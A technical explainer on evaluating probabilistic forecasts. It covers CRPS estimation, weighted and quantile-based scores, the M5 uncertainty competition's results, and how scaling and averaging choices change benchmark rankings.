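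The opposing view is that a forecaster who gave almost no probability to what happened has made a serious mistake, wherever they placed the rest. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that take distance into account. In the influenza challenge, two models had accurate centres but tails that were much too light. They did comparatively well on the CRPS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

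The CRPS also gives forecasters less reason to avoid overconfidence than the logarithmic score does. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a standard deviation 20% too small is about twice the penalty for one 20% too large. Under the CRPS, it is only about a fifth larger. This fits a pattern that Wessel and colleagues describe as well known, in which models fitted by minimising the CRPS tend to produce narrower distributions than models fitted by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. The pattern depends on the model being wrong. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 samples simulated from a normal distribution, and the two methods gave very similar estimates.

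Bracher and colleagues suggest choosing a score according to the consequences of forecast errors. If being 90 beds short is about nine times as bad as being ten short, the CRPS penalizes large misses in the right proportion. But if one large miss could bankrupt a shop or overwhelm a hospital, the CRPS penalizes it too little.

The leniency comes from using the Brier score at each threshold. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, notes that any proper score for yes-or-no events can replace it, including the logarithmic score. If sales pass a threshold that the forecaster gave them a 0.1% chance of passing, the Brier score there is 0.998 and the logarithmic score is 6.9. The version with the logarithmic score takes distance into account and is also harsh on overconfidence, but like the logarithmic score itself, it can be infinite.

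### Estimating the score from simulated values

Many models output simulated values x₁ to x_m instead of a formula. The plain estimator puts them into the second formula:

(1/m)·Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2m²))·ΣΣ |x_i − x_j|.

The double sum has m² terms, which is 400 million for 20,000 simulated values. Jordan and colleagues avoid this by sorting the values first. This is equivalent to treating the i-th smallest value as the quantile at level (i − ½)/m and averaging twice the quantile loss over the m values. They tested the estimator on forecasts of US economic growth for the four quarters of 2014, using 20,000 simulated values for each. The results were within 1% of scores from a more precise method. Estimating the logarithmic score is harder because it requires turning the simulated values into a density first, and in the tails the result can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing.

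With few simulated values, the plain estimator is biased. The double sum includes m terms that compare a value with itself, which are always zero. The estimator therefore understates the spread, subtracts too little, and gives a score that is too high by E|X − X′|/(2m) on average. For a correct forecast, the excess is exactly 1/m of the expected score. If the shop's forecaster supplies ten draws from the correct distribution, the average score is 12.4 instead of 11.3. A colleague who supplies 50 draws from the same distribution averages 11.5 and seems to forecast better.

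The correction divides the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², so that the average excludes terms that compare a value with itself. Meteorologists call the result the fair CRPS, after work by Christopher Ferro in 2014. For the values 80, 100 and 120 and an outcome of 110, the plain estimate is 7.8 and the fair one is 3.3. The difference is large because three of the nine terms compare a value with itself.

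The right version depends on what the values represent. If they are the forecast, each with probability 1/m, the plain formula gives its exact CRPS. If they are a sample from a distribution that the evaluator wants to judge, the fair version is unbiased. Weather services run their models several times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles with 32, 50 and 64 members and uses the fair CRPS, because the plain one would add about 3% to the score of a correct forecast with 32 members and 1.6% to that of one with 64.

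The correction cannot be computed for a single run, because there are no pairs of runs to compare. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) drops the second term in that case, which leaves the absolute error.

### Giving the tail more weight

An evaluator who cares about high outcomes might score only the months in which sales were high. This rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicts a boom every month will look excellent in the boom months, and nobody counts the false alarms. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, avoids the problem by putting the weight inside the integral:

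∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})²·w(x) dx.

A common choice is w(x) = 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. This is the same as raising every value below t to t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. The score stays proper as long as the evaluator sets the weight without looking at the outcome.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the weighted score with a normal temperature forecast with mean 41°C and standard deviation 1°C, for a place where the record is 40°C. With the threshold set at the record and an actual temperature of 43°C, the weighted score is 1.45, almost the same as the ordinary CRPS. If the temperature only reaches 38°C, the ordinary CRPS is 2.44, while the weighted score is 0.60. This is the penalty for the false alarm, and it would be the same if the temperature only reached 30°C.

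They used this score to test whether AI weather models can forecast conditions beyond any in the historical record. They compared four AI ensembles with the leading physics-based one, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on land temperatures and winds in 2022. Two of the four, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2, had been trained on the fair CRPS. The AI models scored better for heat and cold records at almost every forecast horizon and margin above the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer horizons. But a better weighted score did not always mean better probabilities for the records themselves. Some models predicted too many or too few records overall, and some of the gains came mainly from cases in which no record was broken.

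Two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same weighted CRPS, so the evaluator still needs the ordinary CRPS. The choice of threshold can also change how flawed forecasters rank, as Taillardat and colleagues found in a simulation with heavy-tailed outcomes. They warn that a forecaster could report only favourable thresholds, which is a good reason to fix the threshold in advance.

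### Training on a weighted score

Modellers can also train on the weighted score. Wessel and colleagues minimised the ordinary CRPS plus γ times the weighted one, which gives thresholds above t a weight of 1 + γ and all others a weight of 1. The ordinary CRPS is needed because the weighted score alone would leave the forecast below t undetermined.

Even a large γ changes the total only modestly. For the shop, with t at the 0.975 quantile of 139 kettles, the weighted part of a correct forecast's expected score is 0.19 out of 11.3, so γ = 5 adds about 8%. (The weighted part is larger than the share of levels above 0.975, because in a month with sales of 150 the loss at every level includes the stretch from 139 to 150.)

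For wind, Wessel and colleagues set t at 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about 2.5% of observations exceeded. They measured tail miscalibration by checking whether the forecasts gave the right frequency of such winds and the right distribution of speeds among them. With γ = 5, the results on new data changed as follows, compared with training on the CRPS alone:

| Model | Tail miscalibration | Weighted CRPS | Ordinary CRPS |
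|---|---|---|---|
| Linear statistical model | −45% | −0.12% | +0.09% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | −49% | −0.28% | +0.11% |
| Neural network that simulates values | −49% | −0.43% | +0.15% |

Tail miscalibration fell by almost half, while CRPS worsened only slightly. The weighted CRPS barely changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed most of the improvement. Anyone who needs reliable probabilities for extremes should check tail calibration directly.

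Wessel and colleagues also added tail miscalibration to the training loss. In the linear model, this reduced tail miscalibration further, by 65%, but raised the ordinary CRPS by 4.8% and nearly tripled overall miscalibration. In the neural network with a fixed type of distribution, it reduced average tail miscalibration by only 2%, far less than the weighted score did.

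## Quantile loss averaged over several levels

A forecaster who reports several quantiles can receive one score for all of them. The evaluator chooses a grid of J levels, τ₁ to τ_J, doubles the quantile loss at each level and takes the average:

(1/J) · Σ 2·ρ_{τ_j}(q_j, y), summed over j = 1 to J.

Because of the doubling, the average equals the absolute error if the grid contains only the median. If the grid contains the two levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, the average is α/2 times the interval score. With evenly spaced levels, the average approaches the CRPS as the number of levels grows. The score is proper on any grid, because each loss has its lowest expected value at the correct quantile, but the grid determines how much each part of the distribution counts.

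### The weighted interval score

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of US deaths and hospitalizations from many research teams during the pandemic. Each team reported a median and 11 central intervals. Bracher and colleagues explain how to score this format with the weighted interval score (WIS). For a median m and K intervals with miss rates α₁ to α_K, it is

WIS = 1/(K + ½) · [½·|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2)·IS_k],

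where IS_k is the interval score of the k-th interval.

This equals the average of the doubled quantile losses. An interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends, so multiplying it by α/2 gives the sum of those two losses. Half the absolute error is the quantile loss at the median. The square brackets therefore contain the sum of all 2K + 1 quantile losses, and dividing by K + ½ is the same as doubling the sum and dividing by 2K + 1.

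Suppose the kettle forecaster reports a median of 100, a 50% interval from 87 to 113 and a 90% interval from 67 to 133, and the shop sells 120:

| Part of the forecast | Absolute error or interval score | Weight | Weighted score | Quantile losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% interval, 87 to 113 | 26 + 4 × 7 = 54 | 0.25 | 13.5 | 8.25 + 5.25 |
| 90% interval, 67 to 133 | 66 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 2.65 + 0.65 |

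Both calculations give a total of 26.8. Dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 10.7 kettles, compared with a CRPS of 12.0 for the full bell curve.

An early version of the paper by Bracher and colleagues gave the median twice this weight and divided by K + 1, which would make the score 12.3 in this example. They changed the definition because the earlier one did not exactly match the average of the quantile losses. Published WIS figures from 2020 may use either version, so it helps to check which one the evaluator used before comparing them.

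### Three grids in use

Many benchmarks for time series models use the nine deciles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and some developers train on the same grid. *Zeus* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model that outputs exactly these nine quantiles and is trained by minimizing their equally weighted loss. Loss on this grid doesn't measure the shape of the forecast below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile, which together make up a fifth of the distribution.

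The M5 competition, the successor to M4, also used nine levels but spread them differently. They are the median and the ends of four central intervals: 50% (levels 0.25 and 0.75), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995). Four of the nine levels are in the outer 5% of the distribution, so they give the tails far more weight than the CRPS does. However, they leave wide gaps closer to the centre. For example, there is no level between 0.025 and 0.165, so the shop's forecaster could put the 0.1 quantile anywhere from 61 to 80 kettles without changing the score.

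The Forecast Hub used 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. These levels leave no wide gaps, and the four outermost give the tails some extra weight. Only the forecast's shape beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles has no effect on the score, but outcomes do fall there. Bracher and colleagues point out that with forecasts for more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals.

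To see what the grids reward, consider a forecaster who has every quantile from 0.1 to 0.9 right but thinks that sales can't fall below the 0.1 quantile or exceed the 0.9 quantile. All the more extreme quantiles then sit at those two values. The table gives expected scores when outcomes follow a standard normal distribution:

| Grid | Score of a correct forecast | Share from levels up to 0.025 and from 0.975 | Increase if the forecast cuts off both tails |
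|---|---|---|---|
| Nine deciles | 0.617 | 0% | 0% |
| M5, 9 levels | 0.373 | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Forecast Hub, 23 levels | 0.503 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| All 99 percentiles | 0.570 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Exact CRPS | 0.564 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

This fault does not affect the decile score. As a fraction of a correct forecast's score, the penalty is about eight times as large under the M5 score as under the CRPS.

### When a "CRPS" is an average over a grid

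The same correct forecast has an average quantile loss of 0.617 on one grid of levels and 0.373 on another, yet evaluators often report this average as the CRPS. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that makes models forecast values before anyone has observed them. The benchmark converts each model's output to quantiles at a fixed set of levels and uses those to calculate a score labelled the CRPS. The paper lists five other benchmarks that report a CRPS, including GIFT-Eval and ProbTS. Before comparing these figures, readers need to know which levels each benchmark uses and how it scales its scores.

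The decile figure follows from the expected losses of a correct standard normal forecast, which equal the standard normal density at the nine deciles. These losses add up to 2.778, so the average doubled loss is 2 × 2.778/9 = 0.617, 9% above the exact CRPS of 0.564. The average is too high because the grid leaves out the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9, where the expected losses are lowest.

Using all 99 percentiles reduces the error to 1%, but ten better placed levels do as well. The levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 each sit in the middle of a tenth of the distribution, and the average score across them is 0.568. Bracher and colleagues tried a version of the WIS with seven levels, spaced 0.15 apart from 0.05 to 0.95. For the normal forecast it gives 0.545, which is closer to the CRPS than the 0.503 from the Hub's 23 levels.

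The Hub's figure is too low because its four outermost levels have small losses but count as much as the others. Weighting each level by the width of the range of probability levels closest to it corrects this. The median then gets a weight of 0.05, for the range from 0.475 to 0.525, and the 0.01 quantile gets 0.0175. With these weights, the Hub's levels give 0.563, within 0.2% of the exact value. The same correction lowers the decile figure from 0.617 to 0.591, which is still too high because the deciles contain no information about the tails.

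If every forecaster uses the same grid, a constant error of 10% doesn't affect the ranking. For 26 influenza models, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the WIS on the Hub's levels. But the error is not constant when some forecasters issue single numbers. On any grid that is symmetric around the median, a single number's score is its absolute error, so the best single number for a standard normal outcome scores 0.798 on every grid in the table. The apparent value of forecasting uncertainty depends on which quantiles the evaluator asks for, since a correct distribution improves on that score by 23% with the deciles, 29% with the exact CRPS, 37% with the Hub's levels and 53% with the M5 levels.

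### Weights

Even when every level has the same weight, the central levels dominate an average of raw quantile losses. For a correct normal forecast on the M5 grid, the median alone contributes 24% of the total, while the four outermost levels together contribute 9%. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), which adopts the M5 loss, leaves the levels unweighted to represent uncertainty fairly across the whole distribution, but this choice gives the tails little influence on the score.

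The score stays proper under any non-negative weights that the evaluator fixes in advance. The evaluator could, for example, average the interval scores without first multiplying them by α/2. On the M5 grid, this raises the share of the 95% and 99% intervals in the four-interval total from 11% to 65% when the forecast is correct, so a few large misses can decide the ranking.

A compromise is to divide the loss at each level by the loss that a correct normal forecast would have there. Each level then contributes equally if the forecast is correct and the distribution is roughly normal.

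The evaluator can also base the weights on how people will use the forecast. The 0.995 quantile is the correct order for a shop that loses 199 times as much from a missed sale as from a leftover kettle. The 0.005 quantile is correct for a shop with the opposite costs, which are unrealistic. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, a study based on the M5 data, stresses that safety stocks depend on the right side of the sales distribution. A retailer could reasonably give the levels below the median little or no weight, but M5 gave them the same weight as those above it.

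### Crossing quantiles

A model that forecasts each quantile separately can produce a 0.9 quantile below its own 0.8 quantile, which is impossible in any distribution. Quantiles are most likely to cross like this where neighbouring levels are close together and the estimates are noisy. The shop's true 0.975 and 0.99 quantiles are 139.2 and 146.5 kettles. Estimates from 100 past months have standard errors of about 5.3 and 7.5 kettles, so they would cross about one time in five if their errors were independent.

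The averaged loss has no separate penalty for crossing, because it scores each level on its own. A forecaster with crossed quantiles can still beat one whose quantiles are in order. However, sorting the quantiles always improves the score when the levels have equal weights. To see why, write the quantile loss as

ρ_τ(q, y) = τ·(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Suppose the forecasts for levels a < b are in the wrong order, so that q_a > q_b. Swapping them leaves the sum of the two max terms unchanged, since both forecasts are still there. Only the terms with τ change, and the sum of the losses falls by exactly

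(b − a)·(q_a − q_b).

Suppose the shop's forecaster gives 120 as the 0.8 quantile and 115 as the 0.9 quantile. Swapping them lowers the summed loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 kettles, however many the shop sells.

With unequal weights, sorting can make the score worse for some outcomes. If the 0.9 level counts three times as much as the 0.8 level and the shop sells 100 kettles, the swap raises the weighted loss from 8.5 to 9. The forecaster should still sort the quantiles if anyone will use them as a distribution.

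Some methods guarantee that quantiles do not cross. One takes all the quantiles from a single sorted list of simulated values. Another multiplies a positive median by a factor that rises with the level. High-ranking teams in M5 used both approaches.

### The M5 Uncertainty competition

M5 ran on the competition website Kaggle from March to June 2020 and had one contest for point forecasts and another for uncertainty. In the uncertainty contest, entrants forecast nine quantiles of daily unit sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' paper, calls these nine quantiles sufficient to describe the complete distribution of future sales. That overstates what they cover, given the gaps between them, but nine quantiles give far more detail than the single interval in M4.

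The 42,840 series form a hierarchy with 12 aggregation levels. The bottom level has 30,490 series, one for each combination of 3,049 products and ten stores. The other series are sums of these, such as the sales of a department in one store or of a product in one state, up to the total for all products and stores.

For each series and quantile level, the organisers calculated the scaled pinball loss:

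SPL(τ) = [average of ρ_τ(q_t, y_t) over the 28 days] ÷ [average of |y_t − y_{t−1}| in the training data].

According to *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023), the denominator covers only the days from the first sale onward, so the zeros before a product's launch don't shrink it. The organisers averaged this loss over the nine levels, then combined the series with weights based on each one's dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data. The result is the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL). It has no factor of 2, so it corresponds to half a scaled WIS.

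The overall score is the simple average of the scores at the 12 aggregation levels, so the single series of total sales across all stores counts as much as all 30,490 series at the bottom level combined. The top nine levels contain only 154 series but have three quarters of the weight.

### Results by aggregation level

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, had a WSPL of 0.154, and the runner-up, GoodsForecast, had 0.159. De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) report these figures in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*. Their own entry, which used no machine learning, scored 0.162 and came sixth out of 909. They modelled daily sales with a negative binomial distribution whose mean follows recent sales and the calendar, and simulated 10,000 future paths for each series. They had the best score of all entrants at the bottom level, which matters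 most for restocking shelves.

The third-placed team, Nasios and Vogklis (2023), used a different method in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*. They combined decision trees and neural networks to produce a point forecast, treated it as the median, and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile. They chose the factors that gave the lowest WSPL on the last 28 days of known sales.

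For comparison, *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) includes results for a very simple method that uses the quantiles of each series' entire sales history as the forecast. The table shows five of the 12 aggregation levels. ARIMA, one of the organisers' benchmarks, is a standard statistical model that extrapolates from recent values and errors.

| Aggregation level | Series | WSPL of de Rezende and colleagues | Their gain over ARIMA | WSPL of past quantiles (Kolassa) | 99% interval as a multiple of the median (Nasios and Vogklis) |
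|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.081 | 49% | 0.501 | 0.89 to 1.14 |
| Store | 10 | 0.119 | 27% | 0.484 | 0.85 to 1.19 |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.175 | 13% | 0.464 | 0.71 to 1.34 |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.304 | 6% | 0.387 | 0.25 to 2.04 |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 13% | 0.312 | 0.005 to 4.07 |

For total sales, the loss from using past quantiles is six times that of the sixth-placed entry. At the bottom level, the loss is only 18% higher, and Kolassa found past quantiles competitive with the top 50 entries there. Total sales follow strong patterns that a good model can exploit, whereas the sales of one product in one store are mostly noise.

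Nasios and Vogklis found the same thing while tuning their entry. At the bottom level, they gave their model's quantiles a weight of 20% and past sales quantiles a weight of 80%. They also applied this correction more lightly one level up, and they credit it with lifting them to a prize position.

Much of the difficulty comes from zeros, which make up about 68% of daily sales at the bottom level. For a product that sells nothing on 68% of days, the correct forecast is zero at five of the nine quantile levels, so only the other four require skill. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, argues that most of the popular machine learning methods in the competition used objective functions unsuited to data with many zeros and occasional bursts of sales. Kolassa similarly criticises the organisers' benchmarks for assuming normal errors, which can lead to forecasts of negative sales. But the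 ARIMA benchmark seems to have beaten his count-based methods at the bottom level. He suggests that following changes over time may matter more than restricting forecasts to whole numbers.

De Rezende and colleagues had their smallest gains over ARIMA for products summed across stores. They added up the simulated sales from different stores as if they were independent. If a product's sales rise and fall together across stores, assuming independence makes the intervals for the total too narrow, which may partly explain the small gains. The competition scored each series separately, but it also scored the sums, so errors in dependence could still affect the results.

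Good point forecasts were a useful basis for good quantile forecasts. Januschowski, Wang and Torkkola report in *Forecasting with trees* that, in preliminary experiments, a general technique turned the winning entry from the point forecast contest into a highly competitive one for the uncertainty contest.

### Results by quantile level

An overall WSPL doesn't show which quantiles a team forecast well. Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, therefore evaluated the forecasts separately by quantile level and by aggregation level, and compared the results with theoretical predictions. The figures that de Rezende and colleagues published for their own entry show why such a breakdown is useful:

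| Quantile level | Scaled loss | Gain over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 22% |
| 0.165 | 0.201 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.283 | 17% |
| 0.835 | 0.229 | 14% |
| 0.975 | 0.061 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 0.017 | 23% |

The four outermost levels account for 11% of the total loss, close to the 9% expected for a correct normal forecast. The entry improved on ARIMA by similar percentages at the median and at level 0.995, but the improvement at the median lowered the overall score about 18 times as much. A team with limited time would have gained most by working on the central quantiles, even though the organisers chose four of the nine levels from the far tails.

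The gains also differ between the two sides of the distribution, at 28% for level 0.165 but only 14% for level 0.835, which is more relevant to stock decisions. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* concludes from the M5 data that the best method depends on which quantile the user needs. A retailer who stocks to the 0.975 quantile should compare methods at that level instead of relying on the overall ranking.

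Kolassa doubts that small differences in WSPL save retailers much money. Shops often have to order in packs. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12. With simple methods, between 73% and 90% of the 0.975 quantiles for M5's bottom-level series were six units or fewer. A shop that has run out of a product and has to buy 12 at a time will place the same order whether the forecast quantile is four or six.

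## Scaling, averaging and sampling noise

A forecasting competition or benchmark produces thousands of losses for each method. Turning them into one ranking takes three steps, each of which can change the order of the methods. The evaluator divides the losses by a scale factor to remove their units, averages them over series and tasks, and then judges whether the gaps between methods are larger than chance would produce.

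### Why raw losses cannot be averaged

Suppose two methods forecast the shop's kettle sales, about 100 a month, and a bank's card payments, about £20 million a month. Their average CRPS on each series is:

| Method | Kettle sales | Card payments | Raw average, payments in pounds | Raw average, payments in millions of pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | £1,050,000 | 525,005 | 5.5 |
| B | 20 | £1,000,000 | 500,010 | 10.5 |

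When payments are recorded in pounds, B wins because it is 5% better on them, and its loss on kettles has practically no effect even though it is twice A's. If the bank records the same payments in millions, A wins.

Losses in the same unit can also differ greatly in scale. According to *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023), the extra CRPS from a small relative error grows in proportion to the spread of the distribution. For the shop, a forecast standard deviation that is 20% too small adds 0.06 kettles to the expected CRPS in a quiet month with a true standard deviation of 10, and 0.25 in a busy month with one of 40. In an example from spatial statistics, Bolin and Wallin's *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that locations far from any others have wider forecast distributions, so they count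 more when a researcher averages the CRPS over a map. This weighting may suit a shop that pays for errors by the kettle, but a researcher comparing maps may not want remote locations to dominate the average.

### Three denominators

The MSIS divides the losses on each series by that series' in-sample seasonal naive error. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the same denominator in its main probabilistic score, the scaled quantile loss (SQL). The numerator is twice the quantile loss, summed over the nine deciles. Summing instead of averaging changes the score only by a constant factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models. Shchur and colleagues checked that none of their tasks has the near-zero denominators that can make such scores extremely large.

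The weighted quantile loss (wQL) divides by the size of the outcomes instead. With J levels, and sums over all series and time steps, *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) defines it as

wQL = (1/J) · Σ_j [Σ 2·ρ_{τ_j}(q_j, y) ÷ Σ |y|].

This removes the unit if all the series share one, but large series still dominate because the pooled wQL is the average of the separate wQLs, weighted by each series' share of the total outcome. In the example, kettles make up 0.0005% of the total, so B wins again, at about 5.0% to A's 5.25%. If the evaluator gives the two separate wQLs equal weight, A wins, at 7.6% to B's 12.5%.

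Some benchmarks pool less than this formula does. *TimeRSI* (2026) describes how fev-bench calculates the wQL, which it reports as a secondary score. The evaluator pools the series for each target variable in each forecast window, then averages over variables and windows. Two papers can therefore report different wQLs for the same forecasts.

The size of the outcomes is also a poor basis for scaling when the zero point is arbitrary. For temperatures around 10°C (283 K), the same forecast has a wQL about 28 times as high in Celsius as in kelvin. The in-sample naive error is the same in both units because it uses only differences between observations.

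GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length, adds another step. According to *$t_0$* (2026), the evaluator currently calculates the wQL on the nine deciles for each combination and divides it by the wQL of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Both wQLs have the same total outcome in their denominators, so it cancels, leaving the method's total loss divided by the naive forecast's total loss over the same test period.

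This puts the 97 combinations on a common scale, but not the series within them. The monthly data from M4 form a single combination of 48,000 series, and the series with the largest values and errors still dominate it. Dividing by the naive forecast's loss also gives a method a high ratio wherever the naive forecast happened to do well in the test period, even if the method's own errors were small.

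Some papers keep a score's name but change its denominator. Because brain recordings have no obvious season, *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) scales its MSIS for 80% intervals by absolute target values instead of the seasonal naive error, so its figures are not comparable with M4's.

### When the denominator depends on the outcome

Suppose sales of a rare spare part will be 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. The median is 2, and a forecaster should report it if the penalty is the absolute error. But suppose the evaluator divides each error by the outcome:

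| Reported median | Error ÷ outcome if sales are 1 | If 2 | If 4 | Average | Average without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Dividing by the outcome gives the three cases weights of 1, ½ and ¼, which is equivalent to giving them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and scoring with the ordinary absolute error. The best report is now 1, the median of that distribution. Gneiting proves in general that the best report under absolute percentage error is the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. The same reweighting applies to every quantile, so it also distorts intervals and full distributions.

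In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, the pessimist, who always forecast 0.05, had an average absolute percentage error about one eighteenth that of the forecaster who reported the correct mean. A forecast of almost zero did better still, because it can never be more than 100% too low, whereas a sensible forecast can be thousands of percent too high when the outcome is tiny.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome generally makes it improper. Scoring only extreme outcomes is one such case, and it rewards exaggeration. In their simulation, an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean absolute error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the perfect forecast. But when they counted only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error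 was 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecast.

An in-sample denominator avoids this problem because it is fixed before the forecaster reports. If we divide the last column of the table by any such constant, 2 is still the best report.

The pooled denominator of the wQL falls in between. If the evaluator adds up the errors for two independent spare parts and divides by their total sales, the expected ratio is 0.448 when the forecaster reports 2 for both and 0.494 when the forecaster reports 1 for both, so the correct median of 2 already has the lower expected ratio with two parts. For the shop, dividing each month's loss by that month's sales would make the reported median with the lowest expected score about four kettles too low. Pooling twelve independent months reduces this error to about a third of a kettle, because one month's sales have little effect on the year's total.

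Pooling helps only if the outcomes are at least partly independent. If sales of all the spare parts rise and fall together, so that they all sell 1, all sell 2 or all sell 4, the pooled ratio is the same as for a single part and the best report is again 1. A forecaster who expects either a slump or a boom across all series still has a reason to report values that are too low.

Dividing by the naive forecast's loss in the test period can also distort an average of ratios. Suppose last year's sales were 100, the naive forecast repeats that figure, and the forecaster's median for this year is 120. If the evaluator divides the forecaster's error by the naive forecast's error on this one outcome, reporting 100 guarantees a ratio of 1. Reporting 120 could produce a very large ratio if sales turn out close to 100, so the forecaster has a reason to copy the naive forecast.

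The evaluator can also let the denominator depend on the forecast itself, provided that the formula includes a correction. Write c for the CRPS that a forecast would get on average if it were correct. Dividing the CRPS by c alone would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, which makes c larger. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS is equivalent to

CRPS ÷ c + log c,

apart from constants. If the truth has expected CRPS c*, no forecast can have an expected CRPS below c*, so its expected scaled score is at least c*/c + log c. This is smallest at c = c*, which is why the scaled score remains proper. It also penalises the same small relative error equally in quiet and busy months.

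### Averages, skill scores and win rates

After scaling, the evaluator has one number per method and task. If these numbers are ratios to a baseline, ranking methods by their arithmetic mean can give different results depending on the baseline. Suppose method A has losses of 10 and 40 on two tasks, and method B has losses of 20 on both. A's ratios are 0.5 and 2 with B as the baseline, and B's ratios are 2 and 0.5 with A as the baseline. Both pairs average 1.25, so each method appears 25% worse than the other when the other is the baseline.

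The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root, is 1 in both cases. *Chronos* (2024), which introduced a family of foundation models, uses it for this reason and cites a 1986 proof by Fleming and Wallace that it is the only meaningful way to aggregate such ratios. The proof concerns ratios with an arbitrary baseline. A company whose losses are all costs in pounds should add them up instead.

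The geometric mean also removes the incentive to copy the baseline. The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the method's loss minus the logarithm of the baseline's loss, and a forecaster can't influence the baseline's loss. But taking logarithms creates a different incentive when a task contains very few outcomes. If a task has only one outcome, an exact hit would bring its loss, and therefore the geometric mean across all tasks, to zero, so a forecaster would aim for the most likely exact value instead of the median. With thousands of outcomes per task, the average loss is stable and this incentive hardly matters.

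A skill score is one minus the mean ratio of the model's loss to the baseline's, so a score of 40% means the model's loss is on average 40% lower. Shchur and colleagues use the geometric mean, with the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline, and limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. If a model has a ratio of 0.6 on 99 tasks and 100 on one other, its geometric mean is 0.63, but its arithmetic mean is 1.59, which would make it look worse than the baseline.

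A model's win rate is the share of comparisons with other models, over all tasks, in which it has the lower loss, with ties counting as half. It ignores the size of the differences in loss. Shchur and colleagues prove that win rate and average rank put models in the same order. They also show that Elo ratings give this order if every model has forecast every task.

These rules can produce three different winners from the same nine ratios:

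| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 | 50% |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | **67%** |
| R | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.93 | **0.76** | 33% |

P is never bad, Q is usually slightly ahead, and R is excellent on one task.

Real benchmarks have similar disagreements. These are fev-bench results for four models and the baseline, using the SQL:

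| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

The first three models, all pretrained, rank in reverse order on the two measures. AutoETS, an automated form of exponential smoothing, has a much higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast but a far worse skill score, which suggests very large losses on some tasks. Its point forecasts have a skill score of 2.3%, so the problem seems to be mainly its uncertainty estimates.

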